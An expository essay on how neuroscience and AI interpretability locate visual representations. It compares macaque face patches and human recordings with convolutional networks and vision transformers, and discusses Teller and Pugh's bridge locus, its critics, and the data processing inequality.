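# Where Visual Representations Are Located in Brains and Deep Vision Networks

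## What it means to ask where a visual representation is

A visual representation is a state inside a brain or an artificial network that stands for something in a scene, such as an edge at some angle, a cup, or a particular person's face. Brains and deep vision networks both produce these states through a series of *stages*. A stage is usually a cortical area in the brain and a layer or block in a network. A *unit* is a single neuron, or in a network a single channel or activation. Asking where a representation is means asking which stages carry a given content, and which units within them. Neuroscientists have mostly asked this about *percepts*, meaning what a person or animal sees as opposed to the stimulus that reaches the eye. The vision scientists Teller and Pugh called the supposed site of a percept the "bridge locus". Researchers who study the inner workings of artificial networks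 now ask a similar question about layers.

Suppose someone looks at a photograph of a famous actor, his head turned a little to the left, and recognises him. *A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect* reports that, in scalp recordings, the brain's response to familiar faces emerged about 180 milliseconds after the face appeared. Acting on the recognition takes longer. *Fast and Famous* (Barragan-Jason, Besson and colleagues, 2013) puts the fastest recognition of a famous face at around 360 to 390 milliseconds. A network trained on photographs of actors also goes from an image to a name, receiving the picture as a grid of numbers and returning a score for every name it has learned.

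### The face in the brain

Light from the photograph falls on the retina, whose signals travel through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From there they pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), in the lower part of the temporal lobe. This route is the ventral stream. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) says that the ventral stream analyzes the texture and shape of objects and surfaces in detail, while a partly separate dorsal stream represents global spatial information.

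Each neuron along the way has a receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect it. In V1 these fields are small, and the neurons respond to simple features such as short lines at a certain angle. Near the front of IT, according to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*, neurons respond to whole objects or faces and keep responding when the object changes position or size.

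Physiologists have studied face representations in most detail in the macaque monkey, whose IT contains a set of small regions, the face patches, dense with cells that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, summarise the recordings from back to front. Neurons in the rearmost patch, PL, respond to parts of a face. Those in the middle patches, ML and MF, respond to whole faces from a particular view, so the actor's photograph would activate cells tuned to a slightly turned head. Neurons in AL, further forward, still distinguish a profile from a frontal view but respond alike to mirror-image views, such as the left and right profiles. Neurons in AM, at the front, respond to the identity of the face whatever the view.

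That account includes only the feedforward connections from lower to higher areas. The cortex also has lateral connections within each area and feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones. Peters and colleagues report that about two-thirds of all possible pairs of areas are connected, usually in both directions. The cortex even sends feedback to the LGN, though the LGN sends none to the retina. Some connections skip levels, and the response times of different areas overlap.

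In people, the order may be looser still. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (Jacques, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 140 participants. Selectivity for faces rose towards the front of the pathway, but face-selective activity began at about 100 milliseconds almost everywhere along it. So a "stage" in the brain is an area with a rough position in a hierarchy, and it need not finish processing before the next one starts.

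### The face in a network

A convolutional neural network slides a set of small filters over the whole picture. Each filter yields a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies filters to those maps, and pooling steps merge neighbouring positions, so units in deeper layers draw on larger regions of the picture, much as receptive fields grow along the ventral stream. In many such networks the last few layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every position in every channel, and the final layer gives one number per class. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* traces pictures of 25 people in eight views through a network of this type. Most units in the intermediate layers were selective for a view, as in the macaque's middle face patches.

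A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into fixed-size patches and turns each one into a vector called a patch token. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each token separately. The block adds both results to the token's running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Many models also have an extra token, the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image. The model makes its prediction from the final state of that token (Karayalçin, 2026, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*).

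Other models don't use it. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, used a small transformer with 12 blocks and vectors of 192 numbers that averages its patch tokens at the end. In such a model, the token for a patch over the actor's left eye holds no information about his mouth until an attention step adds it. To measure how much this exchange improves classification, Murphy trained a version without attention. It classified 69.2% of photographs from 100 classes correctly, compared with 78.2% for the full model, so much of the classification needs no exchange between patches. Because tokens in the same block can hold different information, a location in a transformer has two coordinates, the block and the token, whereas a brain area or a convolutional layer has one position in the chain.

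Both kinds of network, in their standard form, run once from input to output. They have no counterpart to the cortex's feedback.

### One unit or many, one stage or several

People often conflate two questions about location. The first is whether a single unit carries the content or a pattern over many units of the same stage does. The second is whether the content belongs to one stage or several stages carry or build it. "Distributed" can answer either question, so the word needs a qualifier, either *distributed within a stage* or *distributed across stages*.

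Information about whether a face is familiar seems to be distributed across neurons within one stage of visual processing, the human midfusiform gyrus, a face-selective region on the underside of the temporal lobe. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* reports recordings from five people who looked at familiar and unknown faces. Individual neurons showed no preference for familiar faces, but the activity of the whole recorded population consistently distinguished familiar from unknown faces, about 50 milliseconds after the first sign that the image was a face.

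For a content distributed across stages, the mirror-image tuning of patch AL is a useful case, because Farzmahdi and colleagues found similar tuning in convolutional networks and worked out how it arises. Let *x* be an image, *g* a left-right flip, and *f* the processing up to the last convolutional layer. Training a network to tell apart objects with matching left and right halves makes *f* approximately *equivariant*: a flipped image produces a flipped set of maps, so *f(g(x)) = g(f(x))*. These maps still differ between a left and a right profile. Now let *h* be a step that pools over positions and so ignores where on the map a response falls. Then

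*h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))*

and the pooled response is the same for both profiles. In AlexNet, an early and much-studied convolutional network, the index that Farzmahdi and colleagues used for mirror-image tuning stayed below 0.1 for faces throughout the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. A measurement would find the property there. Much of the work that produces it happens earlier, in layers that do not show it.

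Knowing whether one unit or many carry a representation does not tell us which stage of processing it is in. Thousands of neurons may jointly represent something and all lie in one area, so a population code is not evidence against a single site. Nor does finding a neuron that responds only to the actor show that the representation is confined to that neuron's area, since other areas may contain similar neurons.

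### Present, readable, used

Even when the units and stages are specified, the claim that an area represents the actor's identity is ambiguous. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. Accordingly, saying that a content is "at" a stage can mean that information about it is present there, that later processing could read it out in a simple way, or that later processing does use it.

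Information about the actor is *present* at a stage if the activity there depends statistically on who is in the picture. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) put this in terms of information theory in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. The entropy *H(s)* of a feature *s* measures the uncertainty about its value. The mutual information *I(s;r)* measures how much knowing the neural response *r* reduces that uncertainty. They define the *sensitivity* of the response as *I(s;r)/H(s)*, which runs from 0 to 1.

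By this measure, no area does better than the retina. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, mutual information cannot increase along a causal chain. A later stage cannot hold more information about the photographed face than the retina passed on, and a network layer cannot hold more than the pixels do. Testing for this information can therefore rule out a stage that lacks it, but cannot identify the stage where recognition happens.

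Two other measures from Pohl and colleagues describe what does change along the way. *Specificity*, *I(s;r)/H(r)*, is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains. *Invariance* to another feature *n*, such as the viewing angle, is 1 − *I(n;r|s)/H(r|s)*. For a given person, invariance is 1 when the angle explains none of the response's variability and 0 when it explains all of it.

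The measures can differ even in a toy case where two people are each photographed from eight angles and all 16 pictures are equally likely. The person's identity is then 1 bit of information. If the retina has a different pattern for each picture, *H(r)* is 4 bits, and the retina scores 1 on sensitivity, 1/4 on specificity and 0 on invariance to angle. If a late area has four equally likely patterns, two per person, and noise determines which of the two occurs regardless of angle, its sensitivity is still 1, but its specificity is 1/2 and its invariance is 1. The late area has discarded the angle without gaining any information about the person.

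*Readable* describes the format of the information. The usual test is whether a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the units' activities with a threshold, can separate the actor from other people. The reasoning, set out in *Decoding the Brain*, is that a single neuron receiving the pattern as input could do roughly the same thing in one step, so whatever the classifier recovers should be directly available to the next stage. Object identity passes this test in IT but not at the retina.

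Baker and colleagues think the linear standard could be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. They think it could also be too lenient, because connections between neurons are sparse and a downstream neuron may never receive the pattern that the classifier uses. They also compare the retina to an encrypted file, which can count as representing its original contents only for someone who has the key. Readability therefore always depends on the reader, and a person's own visual system does have the key to that person's retina.

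A content is *used* at a stage if changing the activity there changes the system's behaviour or output in the way we would predict from the content. If the activity that goes with one actor is replaced with the activity that goes with another, the viewer or network should give the second actor's name. Disrupting recognition is not enough, since destroying V1 would also do that, which would be a poor reason to say V1 represents actors by name. Baker and colleagues also count effects that don't reach behaviour, as when activity contributes to a working memory that the person never acts on.

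An experiment can locate a representation in one of these senses without locating it in another. Baker and colleagues cite a convolutional network, trained only to categorise objects, in which a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the input or output layers. Learning whether the network uses that information takes a different experiment. In the frog, by contrast, physiologists have known for decades that the optic tectum, a midbrain structure, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the capture of prey, but they still debate the content and format of the representation.

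Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels because each serves different research. That seems right for the word "representation" in general, but anyone making a claim about location has to specify which sense they mean. The actor's identity can be present from the retina onwards, readable only much later, and used in just some of the places where it is readable, so two researchers who point to different areas may not disagree. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns that researchers studying sensory systems often move too easily from finding that information is present to claiming that the brain uses it as a representation.

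### Representations and percepts

An electrical socket can look like a face. The stimulus is a socket, but the percept is of something facelike. A network that labels the socket "face" has made an error, and if its task was to find faces, we can fairly say that it misrepresents the socket. That doesn't mean it sees a face. An engineer could find out what information a layer holds, in what format, and how it affects the output without learning whether the network experiences anything. The term "representation" therefore applies to both brains and networks, while "percept" applies only to people and animals.

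The distinction also matters within the brain, where an area might carry the actor's identity in all three senses without determining what the viewer sees. For instance, it might only guide the viewer's eye movements. To connect activity with seeing, an experimenter needs evidence of what the subject saw, usually a report.

### Kinds of evidence

Recordings from single neurons, or from single units in a network, provide evidence about whether one unit or many represent a given content. Decoding tests what information can be read out at each successive stage. In networks, the standard decoding tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a stage's activity while the network's weights are frozen. To separate what a subject perceives from the stimulus itself, experimenters hold the image fixed and look for activity that changes with the subject's report.

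Testing whether a brain or network uses a representation requires intervening on it. Researchers can remove part of the system, through lesions in brains or ablations in networks, or introduce activity, through electrical stimulation in brains or activation patching in networks. Activation patching copies activity from a run on one image into a run on another. Timing can show whether a signal reaches an area on the first pass or returns to it later through feedback. Researchers also compare how brain areas and network layers respond to the same images, to test whether the two sequences of stages correspond.

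## Arguments for and against a single site where percepts form

An experimenter needs a rule to connect a recording from neurons with a person's report of what they see. Davida Teller called such rules *linking propositions* in a 1984 essay (reprinted in *Vision and Mind*, Noë and Thompson 2002). The most specific ones have the form "people perceive X whenever neurons Y are in states Z". For the photograph of the actor, X would be the actor, Y might be a group of cells in the temporal lobe, and Z would be the firing patterns that go with seeing him.

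Teller thought experimenters could test such a claim by collecting as many different stimuli as possible that produce the percept, and an equally varied set that do not. They would then check whether the neurons enter the states Z for every stimulus in the first set and none in the second.

Other linking propositions apply to vision in general. Nearly all vision scientists accept that if two stimuli put the nervous system in the same state, the person has the same sensation. It follows that if a person can tell two stimuli apart, the stimuli must produce different states. It is riskier to infer that stimuli that look exactly alike produce the same state, because they may affect the eye differently and a later stage may discard the difference. Teller therefore allowed only the inference that their signals become indistinguishable somewhere in the visual system, at or before the neurons that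 directly underlie the percept. This assumes that there is such a set of neurons.

### The bridge locus

Teller and Pugh had named those neurons the bridge locus in 1983. They treated the visual system as a chain of deterministic maps, which Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, sets out before criticising it. A map here is a rule that assigns to every state of one stage a single state of the next:

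*S → Φ(0) → Φ(1) → … → Φ(n) → Ψ*

M0 maps *S*, the set of external stimuli, to *Φ(0)*, the set of possible photoreceptor states, described by how much light each photoreceptor has absorbed. M1 to Mn each map one set of neural states to the next. The final map, M\*, maps *Φ(n)* to *Ψ*, the set of conscious visual percepts. The bridge locus consists of the neurons whose states make up *Φ(n)*.

Teller and Pugh said that a particular pattern of activity in the neurons of the bridge locus is *necessary* for a particular percept, and that activity elsewhere in the visual system is not. Seeing a photograph normally requires a working retina, but on their view only because the retina drives later neurons. If the bridge locus could be stimulated in the right way in someone with no retina, the percept would presumably still occur. Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) note in *Finding out about filling-in*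 that this argument also makes the activity *sufficient*. If the neurons are in the right state, the person has the percept, whatever is happening upstream.

Teller's comparison of stimuli can't establish all of this. In a deterministic chain, the state of the retina also determines what the person will see, so a retinal linking proposition could pass the same test. To find the bridge locus, an experimenter would have to produce the activity at a proposed site without its usual causes, and also prevent that activity while leaving everything else in place.

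Teller suspected that M\* is many-to-one, with more states of the bridge locus than sensations. If so, no single firing pattern is necessary for seeing the actor, and the neurons only have to be in one of the patterns that belong to Z.

Movshon considers the bridge locus practically the same idea as the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the minimal neural activity jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept. Noë and Thompson also treat the two as equivalent. But a percept could have an NCC and no bridge locus. Suppose either of two separate groups of neurons could produce the percept of the actor without the other. Activity in each group would be minimally sufficient and so be an NCC, but neither group would be necessary, so there would be no bridge locus in Teller and Pugh's sense. An argument against the bridge locus is therefore not always an argument against the NCC.

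Even before anyone knows where the bridge locus is, the concept can help researchers use what people see to work out the order of visual stages. People ordinarily never see a colour that is both reddish and greenish. Theories of colour vision explain this with a channel that signals red by departing from its resting state in one direction and green by departing in the other, so it cannot signal both at once. In 1983, however, Crane and Piantanida reported that some people did see a reddish green under highly unnatural viewing conditions. Teller reasoned that if the two sensations can occur together, the stage where their codes exclude each other must come before the bridge locus. This inference assumes that the visual system has a last stage.

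Noë and Thompson report that most vision scientists believe every conscious perceptual state has a set of neurons whose activity is sufficient for it as a matter of scientific law. On this view, denying that such neurons exist would mean giving up on a scientific explanation of perceptual experience. This is a reason to expect some set of neurons for each state, but not to expect that they lie close together or are the same neurons on every occasion.

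Teller and Pugh's argument about the retina can also apply to later stages. Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, points out that cochlear implants let deaf people hear, and that stimulating the cortex of an awake person can evoke sensations. Experiments like these can show that the bypassed stages are unnecessary, but many stages might remain. Teller herself noticed that researchers had been moving the supposed site to later stages. In the 1960s it was easy to think of cells in the visual cortex as the immediate basis of perception, but by 1984 many researchers regarded V1 as a relatively early stage.

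### The inner observer

Critics of the bridge locus suspect that a final stage where the percept is complete makes sense only if somebody is there to look at it. Explaining sight this way risks the homunculus regress. If we see the photograph because an inner observer, or *homunculus*, looks at a picture of it in the brain, then the observer must see that picture too. If that requires another picture and another observer, the explanation never ends.

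M\* does not mention an observer, and Teller objected to hidden observers in other people's theories. Her example was Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes that people see at the ends of a gradual change from dark to light. Textbooks explained them by the firing of ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, and some experimenters had found peaks and dips of firing in about the right places in cats. But this explanation leaves out how the pattern survives all the later stages and how it produces a percept. Teller called it a "remote homunculus theory", in which a little man sees the stripes by looking down at the ganglion cells through a magical telescope. Pessoa and colleagues make a similar charge against David Marr, who held that the visual system builds descriptions of the world from images, when they ask who is reading those descriptions.

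The psychologist Fred Attneave replied to the regress objection in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). The regress arises only if the inner agent has to do everything the whole person does. If other processes have already found the edges in a photograph and separated a face from the background, the agent has less to do, and a theorist can divide the remaining work again. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended inner agents on the same condition, that none of them has all the talents it is supposed to explain. A hierarchy of ever simpler agents can end with parts that can only fire or not fire.

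Edwards argues that if the relation between input and percept is a problem for part of the brain, it is the same problem for the whole brain. Anyone who thinks it has a solution for the whole brain should therefore allow that it may have one for a part.

I think these replies refute the claim that any internal reader of representations is absurd, but they don't show that a single reader receives a finished percept. Attneave's and Dennett's version divides the work of recognising the actor among agents that can't individually recognise him, which removes one reason to expect the whole percept to form in one place. Edwards's version allows for a part of the brain that receives the whole percept, but gives no evidence that such a part exists.

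Dennett argues against what he calls the *Cartesian theatre*, a place in the brain where contents become conscious by appearing before an inner audience. Pessoa and colleagues explain that few scientists would defend such a place, but Dennett thinks many still make the mistake behind it. These scientists treat consciousness as a property of individual contents, much as truth is a property of individual sentences. If that were right, there would have to be an exact place and moment at which each content became conscious.

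Dennett compares consciousness to fame. A person can't be famous for one second, or famous with nobody else around. Similarly, on his "multiple drafts" model, a content becomes conscious only by lasting long enough to have certain effects on memory and on the control of behaviour. A viewer's brain responds to an actor's familiar face before the viewer reports recognising it, but on this model the recognition need not become conscious at any one instant in between.

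If Dennett is right, a percept does not become conscious at any single site, however large or changeable, because becoming conscious consists in having effects on several systems over time. Linking propositions, which relate percepts to neural activity, could still be true, since the neurons could be spread across much of the brain and the activity could last hundreds of milliseconds. But the argument against a single site depends on Dennett's theory of consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block, whose view Movshon summarises, distinguishes the experience of motion from the availability of information about motion for reasoning and action. Someone who accepts that distinction can hold that an experience occurs at one stage before it has any of the effects Dennett requires.

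### Does the neural activity have to resemble the percept?

The *Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet effect* illustrates the dispute. Two adjacent rectangles have the same luminance except near their shared border, where there is a narrow peak on the left side and a narrow trough on the right. Under suitable conditions, people see two uniform rectangles, one brighter than the other, even though the luminance differs only near the border.

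One explanation assumes a bridge locus whose activity has the same layout as the percept. If so, some part of the brain must have a continuous region of stronger activity beside a continuous region of weaker activity, with a step between them. Since the retina receives no such pattern, the brain must spread the signal from the edge across each rectangle. This reasoning relies on what Pessoa and colleagues call *analytic isomorphism*, the requirement that any adequate explanation of a percept end at a bridge locus where the neural activity corresponds in form to what the person sees. Researchers usually take this correspondence to be spatial, as if the brain contained a screen.

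Analytic isomorphism is a rule about what counts as an explanation, which makes it stronger than the isomorphism proposed by the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. Köhler thought that the organisation of experience and the underlying brain processes share a structure of functional relations, not that the brain contains a literal picture. He did not extend this principle to qualities such as brightness, and on one reading he considered it a hypothesis that needed testing.

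Dennett rejects the rule because a representation need not have the properties it represents. The brain could represent a surface as uniformly bright with a single label, much as a painting-by-numbers kit uses one number for a region. It could also ignore a lack of information. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves and there are no receptors, yet nobody notices a hole. This may be because the cortex has never received signals from there and so registers nothing missing.

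Dennett's best-known example is wallpaper covered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees at once that they are all Marilyns, although the eye can fixate only a few at a time and peripheral vision is too coarse to tell a Marilyn from a coloured shape. Dennett supposes that the brain concludes the rest are Marilyns without forming images of them. He considers talk of the brain "filling in" a sign that someone still believes in the Cartesian theatre, a single place in the brain where percepts are displayed.

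Pessoa and colleagues agree that we cannot infer the layout of neural activity from the layout of a percept. But they reject the conclusion that filling-in is a myth, since the brain might do it anyway. They cite an experiment by Paradiso and Nakayama (1991), who flashed a bright disc and then a mask of thin lines, each for 16 milliseconds. The centre of the disc looked much darker when the mask followed 50 to 100 milliseconds after the disc, but nearly normal when the mask came later. The further the mask's lines were from the edge of the disc, the later the mask had to come to have its greatest effect.

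We would expect this if a brightness signal travels inwards from the edge and a new contour can block it on the way. Paradiso and Nakayama estimated the signal's speed at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second, so it would need about 33 to 45 milliseconds to cover five degrees. Attaching a label also takes time, but it isn't obvious why that time should grow with distance. Paradiso and Nakayama considered other explanations, such as inhibition between neighbouring neurons, and found them implausible.

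Neural recordings add to the case. Rossi and colleagues (1996) found that a significant percentage of cells in the cat's primary visual cortex followed perceived brightness and not just the light falling in their receptive fields. Von der Heydt and colleagues found that many V2 cells in monkeys responded to illusory contours as if they were real edges.

Some neural activity resembles the percept, at least roughly, but this doesn't show that the activity is the bridge locus. Later stages of processing might convert the filled-in pattern into another format, and the pattern might be necessary for the percept only in the way that the retina is. Pessoa and colleagues can therefore consistently accept filling-in and reject the bridge locus.

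They reject the bridge locus for three reasons. First, they say a single final stage is not logically necessary, so we should accept one only if there is physiological evidence for it. This removes a presumption in favour of the bridge locus but does not count against it. Second, dense connections run in both directions between visual areas, making it hard to say which stage is last. However, a set of neurons within these loops could still be necessary and sufficient for a percept. Third, cells in visual areas are sensitive to many attributes at once, which is a problem only for a site made up of neurons that each signal one feature.

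Their last reason is that a percept may depend on groups of neurons that briefly coordinate their activity, perhaps by firing in synchrony. The neurons that support one percept might then be scattered over several areas and belong to different groups a moment later. This counts against a fixed site, but a definite set of neurons could still support the percept at any given moment. Pessoa and colleagues acknowledge that the bridge locus need not be one type of cell in one area, but they think a term for a *location* is then of little use and prefer to abandon it.

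*Revising locus of the bridge between neuroscience and perception* (1998), a commentary on their article, proposes keeping the term but redefining the bridge locus as dynamic, independent of representation and open to influence from top-down processes. This answers much of the anatomical objection, because a dynamic site can include different cells at different times, and a site open to top-down influence can sit within the cortex's feedback loops. But the revised idea is much less informative than the original, because "the bridge locus" no longer refers to the same cells from one percept to the next.

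The two sides also disagree about what has perceptual content. Pessoa and colleagues distinguish the content of a person's perception from that of the person's brain states. When a person sees a wall of Marilyns, for example, the brain may contain a label. The commentary equates this denial of "uniformity of content" with dualism. That seems too strong, because Pessoa and colleagues accept that facts about the brain determine what the person sees. They deny only that the two contents must be of the same kind or share a layout.

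A more radical theory, which Noë and Thompson describe, rejects every site in the brain, even one spread over the whole cortex. O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing is the activity of exploring the world with a practised grasp of how movements change what the eyes receive. On this view, neural activity is necessary for seeing but not sufficient, so M\* cannot start from neural states alone. The sensations people report when their cortex is stimulated are a difficulty for the theory, since there is no object to explore. A defender could reply that these people have already learned how to look, but what they learned must somehow be present in the brain during the stimulation.

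### Movshon's three objections

Movshon thinks that a locus must be compact compared with the rest of the visual system and the brain, with neurons of contrasting function before and after it in the processing chain. The revised bridge locus would have difficulty meeting this condition. The word "locus" means a distinct place, and he doubts that it is helpful to apply it to neurons scattered through many areas. He therefore doesn't need his three objections, about anatomy, probability and awareness, to prove that no set of neurons could underlie perception.

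Movshon observes that Teller's way of thinking suits the retina, the LGN and V1, where signals largely pass from one stage to the next. Physiologists had only begun to explore the later visual areas when Teller and Pugh wrote. In 1991 Felleman and Van Essen published the first comprehensive account of the connections among those areas and emphasised their hierarchical order. Anatomists then knew of fewer than half as many connections as they do now. Hilgetag and colleagues showed in 1996 that more than one hierarchical ordering of the areas fits the connections. Information about the same photograph might take several routes at once, some of them looping back or passing through structures below the cortex.

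Movshon asks what reason is left to believe in a single, stable M\*. Many routes could still lead to the same neurons, so the anatomy does not rule out a common destination. But it does not guarantee one either, because a network with loops, unlike a serial chain, need not have a last stage. Loops also make Teller's inference about reddish green less secure, because "before the bridge locus" has a clear meaning only if the stages have an order.

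On probability, his complaint is that the bridge locus fits best with an older picture, in which a few neurons each signal the presence of their own favourite feature and noise is a nuisance. Many researchers now think of perception as inference from uncertain evidence. In their Bayesian models, the probability of a scene given an image follows the rule

*p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)*

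The likelihood, *p(image | scene)*, measures how well each possible scene would account for the image. The prior, *p(scene)*, is how probable the scene was beforehand. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2002 that a prior for slow, smooth motion can explain a variety of illusions in which people misperceive movement because they rely on an assumption that is usually correct.

Movshon asks where priors are located if percepts depend on them. A separate population of neurons might encode a prior and combine its signals with those from the senses. Or the prior might lie in the mixture of preferences among the sensory neurons themselves. If more neurons prefer common orientations than rare ones, for example, the population already favours common orientations without other neurons having to store that expectation. Both may be true. Separate populations might encode expectations that change quickly,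 while the preferences of sensory neurons might encode those that developed over a lifetime or through evolution.

He grants that this does not invalidate the bridge locus, but he thinks it makes the locus's neurons likely to be widely dispersed in space, time and function. Of his three objections, I find this one the weakest. A prior can influence a percept without being part of its immediate basis, just as the retina can, and the combined result might still form in one place. Noise makes the bridge locus insufficient only if M\* itself is random. If noise enters only through the maps before *Φ(n)*, the same photograph may produce different states of the bridge locus on different occasions, but each state can still determine a percept.

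Movshon's objection about awareness starts from the similarity between the bridge locus and the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). Researchers have proposed many widely separated brain areas for the NCC. Movshon considers area MT, which responds to visual motion, the strongest cortical candidate for any kind of percept. But even Block, who argues for MT, thinks it plays this role only while signals return to it from other areas. The same neurons would then be the site of a percept at one time and not at another. Other researchers have suggested that a percept requires particular patterns of timing.

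That is a good argument against identifying the site by brain area alone, but not against linking propositions, which have always specified states as well as neurons. A theorist could make the returning signals part of Z, the states that MT has to be in. If the neurons that send those signals must also be active for the percept to occur, they belong in Y, and the larger site may no longer be compact.

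Movshon also suspects that brain imaging makes a single site look more plausible than it is. Functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow, detects small, strongly active regions better than weak activity spread over a large area. Researchers then usually display statistical significance instead of signal strength and set a high threshold, which leaves a few bright spots. He concludes that the bridge locus, though not a false concept, has become "too complex and amorphous" to guide research as Teller intended. I think he is right about a compact locus, but the case against a large or changing set of neurons is mostly that it would be inconvenient to study.

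### A representation for whom?

Edwards focuses on what receives a representation. A neon sign may represent a brand of drink, but it works as a representation only when it provides an input to someone in the street. He calls the pattern that sends out the signals the *representation-as-origin*, and the pattern that arrives at a particular recipient the *representation-as-input*. The recipient, or *consumer*, can be a person or any part of the brain that receives the signals and responds to them.

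He illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose that 73,456 out of a million cells in the visual cortex are firing in response to a scene. Each cell's output has thousands of branches, and no other cell receives all of them. Perhaps 6,228 of the active cells send branches to each cell in a group in the temporal lobe, and 18,992 to each cell in a group in the prefrontal cortex. The original pattern then contributes to many inputs with different contents and functions, even though it is natural to call it one representation. The question of where the scene is represented therefore has no complete answer until we specify which receiving cells we mean.

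This also counts against analytic isomorphism. When a person looks at a row of tree trunks, the active cells in the visual cortex may form a matching row of stripes. Edwards argues that the match itself has no effect, because cells pass on information only through their connections, and no part of the brain, including those cells, receives information about where the cell bodies lie.

The consumers of a signal, meaning the cells that receive it, also make it harder to say where recognition happens. In a hypothetical set of 100 cells, each recognises a different mammal. When a dog appears, signals about its legs, fur and muzzle go to many of these cells, but only the dog cell fires. The dog's features are therefore represented as input even to cells that do not recognise dogs. The dog cell then represents "dog" to later cells without passing on the details of the muzzle or fur.

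Edwards's distinction is useful whatever one thinks about consciousness. It explains why the same representation can look distributed when an experimenter records its origin and local when the experimenter asks about a recipient. But Edwards also proposes a much stronger hypothesis about percepts. Teller had already described a dilemma about whether neurons that jointly determine what someone sees must send signals that converge on another neuron. If the signals need not converge, it is unclear how cells that never interact can act jointly. If they must, there may be too few neurons for every possible percept to have its own.

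Edwards accepts convergence. He holds that a percept is the pattern of signals arriving at a neuron's dendrites, the branches on which it receives input. One neuron can receive many patterns, so his account avoids the problem of having too few neurons to reserve one for each percept.

William James discussed a single "pontifical" cell that has all of a person's experiences. Edwards finds this implausible. People who lose large areas of cortex still perceive, though less well, so he concludes that a cortical percept cannot depend on one small region. He prefers the idea that many cells each receive the whole percept at once. Such cells would need input from all the senses and from memory, and outputs that could reach most of the pathways controlling movement, including speech. Nobody would notice the duplication, because no cell would receive information that other cells had the same input.

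Edwards proposes that many individual cells each have their own percept, but no experiment he cites shows that any cell does. His argument depends on the premise that everything in a percept must be available together to one physical recipient, which Dennett would deny. He also treats the match between a cell's input and an experience as a fact with no further explanation. If the hypothesis were true, percepts would form at many very small sites instead of a single one. Each site might be sufficient for a percept, but none would be necessary, since the others could continue without it.

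Edwards also disagrees with Pessoa and colleagues about what makes a set of neurons a group. He argues that silent cells matter to the content of a percept, because a pattern means "line" only if cells on either side of the line are not signalling the same colour. The boundaries of a representation therefore can't depend solely on which cells are active. If he is right, synchronous firing is not enough to define the groups that Pessoa and colleagues suggest as an alternative to the bridge locus. The definition would also have to include cells that could have fired but did not, and whose silence affected some recipient.

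## What the structure of a feedforward network implies about location

Movshon's first objection to the bridge locus was that the later visual areas do not form a chain. Many deep networks do form one, or nearly so, which makes it possible to ask what Teller and Pugh's picture would settle if it were right. Write the chain as

*S → X1 → X2 → … → Xn → Y*

where *S* is the stimulus, *X1* to *Xn* are the states of successive stages, and *Y* is the output, such as the name a network gives to the actor in the photograph. Each stage depends on the one just before it and on nothing else, except perhaps random noise.

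Being a strict chain, with no connections that skip a stage, is a stronger condition than being feedforward. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) defines a feedforward network as a multilayer network whose connections contain no cycles, which still allows connections that skip a stage.

### How much information each stage holds

The data processing inequality came up earlier as the reason no visual area holds more information about a face than the retina. Its proof is short. Take two neighbouring stages, *Xk* and *Xk+1*. We can add up their joint information about the stimulus in either order:

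*I(S; Xk, Xk+1) = I(S; Xk) + I(S; Xk+1 | Xk) = I(S; Xk+1) + I(S; Xk | Xk+1)*

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know the state of *Xk*, the state of *Xk+1* tells us nothing more about the stimulus, because everything it has from the stimulus came through *Xk*. The term *I(S; Xk+1 | Xk)* is therefore zero. The final term can't be negative, so

*I(S; Xk) ≥ I(S; Xk+1)*

A later stage of a feedforward network can't hold more information about the stimulus, or about any feature of it such as who is in the picture, than the earlier stage it is computed from. The amounts are equal only if the later stage keeps all the information the earlier one had. According to *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018), convolutional and pooling layers lose information, so in most vision networks the total information about the stimulus falls with depth.

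Information about the output, by contrast, never decreases with depth. Applying the same inequality to *Xk → Xk+1 → Y* gives *I(Xk; Y) ≤ I(Xk+1; Y)*. If the stages are noisy, a late stage can predict a person's answer better than an early one simply because less noise comes after it. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) describes any layer as a possible "cut point" from which to look back to the source or forward to the target. The amount of information about either one can be a reason to choose an end of the chain, but not a stage in the middle.

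Measurements sometimes appear to break the inequality. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) explains that researchers plot estimates of mutual information, often made by sorting activations into bins, and that the binned layers need not form a chain even when the real ones do. With coarse bins, a wide layer can also get a higher estimate than a narrow one just because it has more possible patterns. Murphy also notes that a standard network turns each image into an exact point, for which "information" is hard to define in practice. He adds noise to the messages between patches during training so that he can measure and limit the information they carry.

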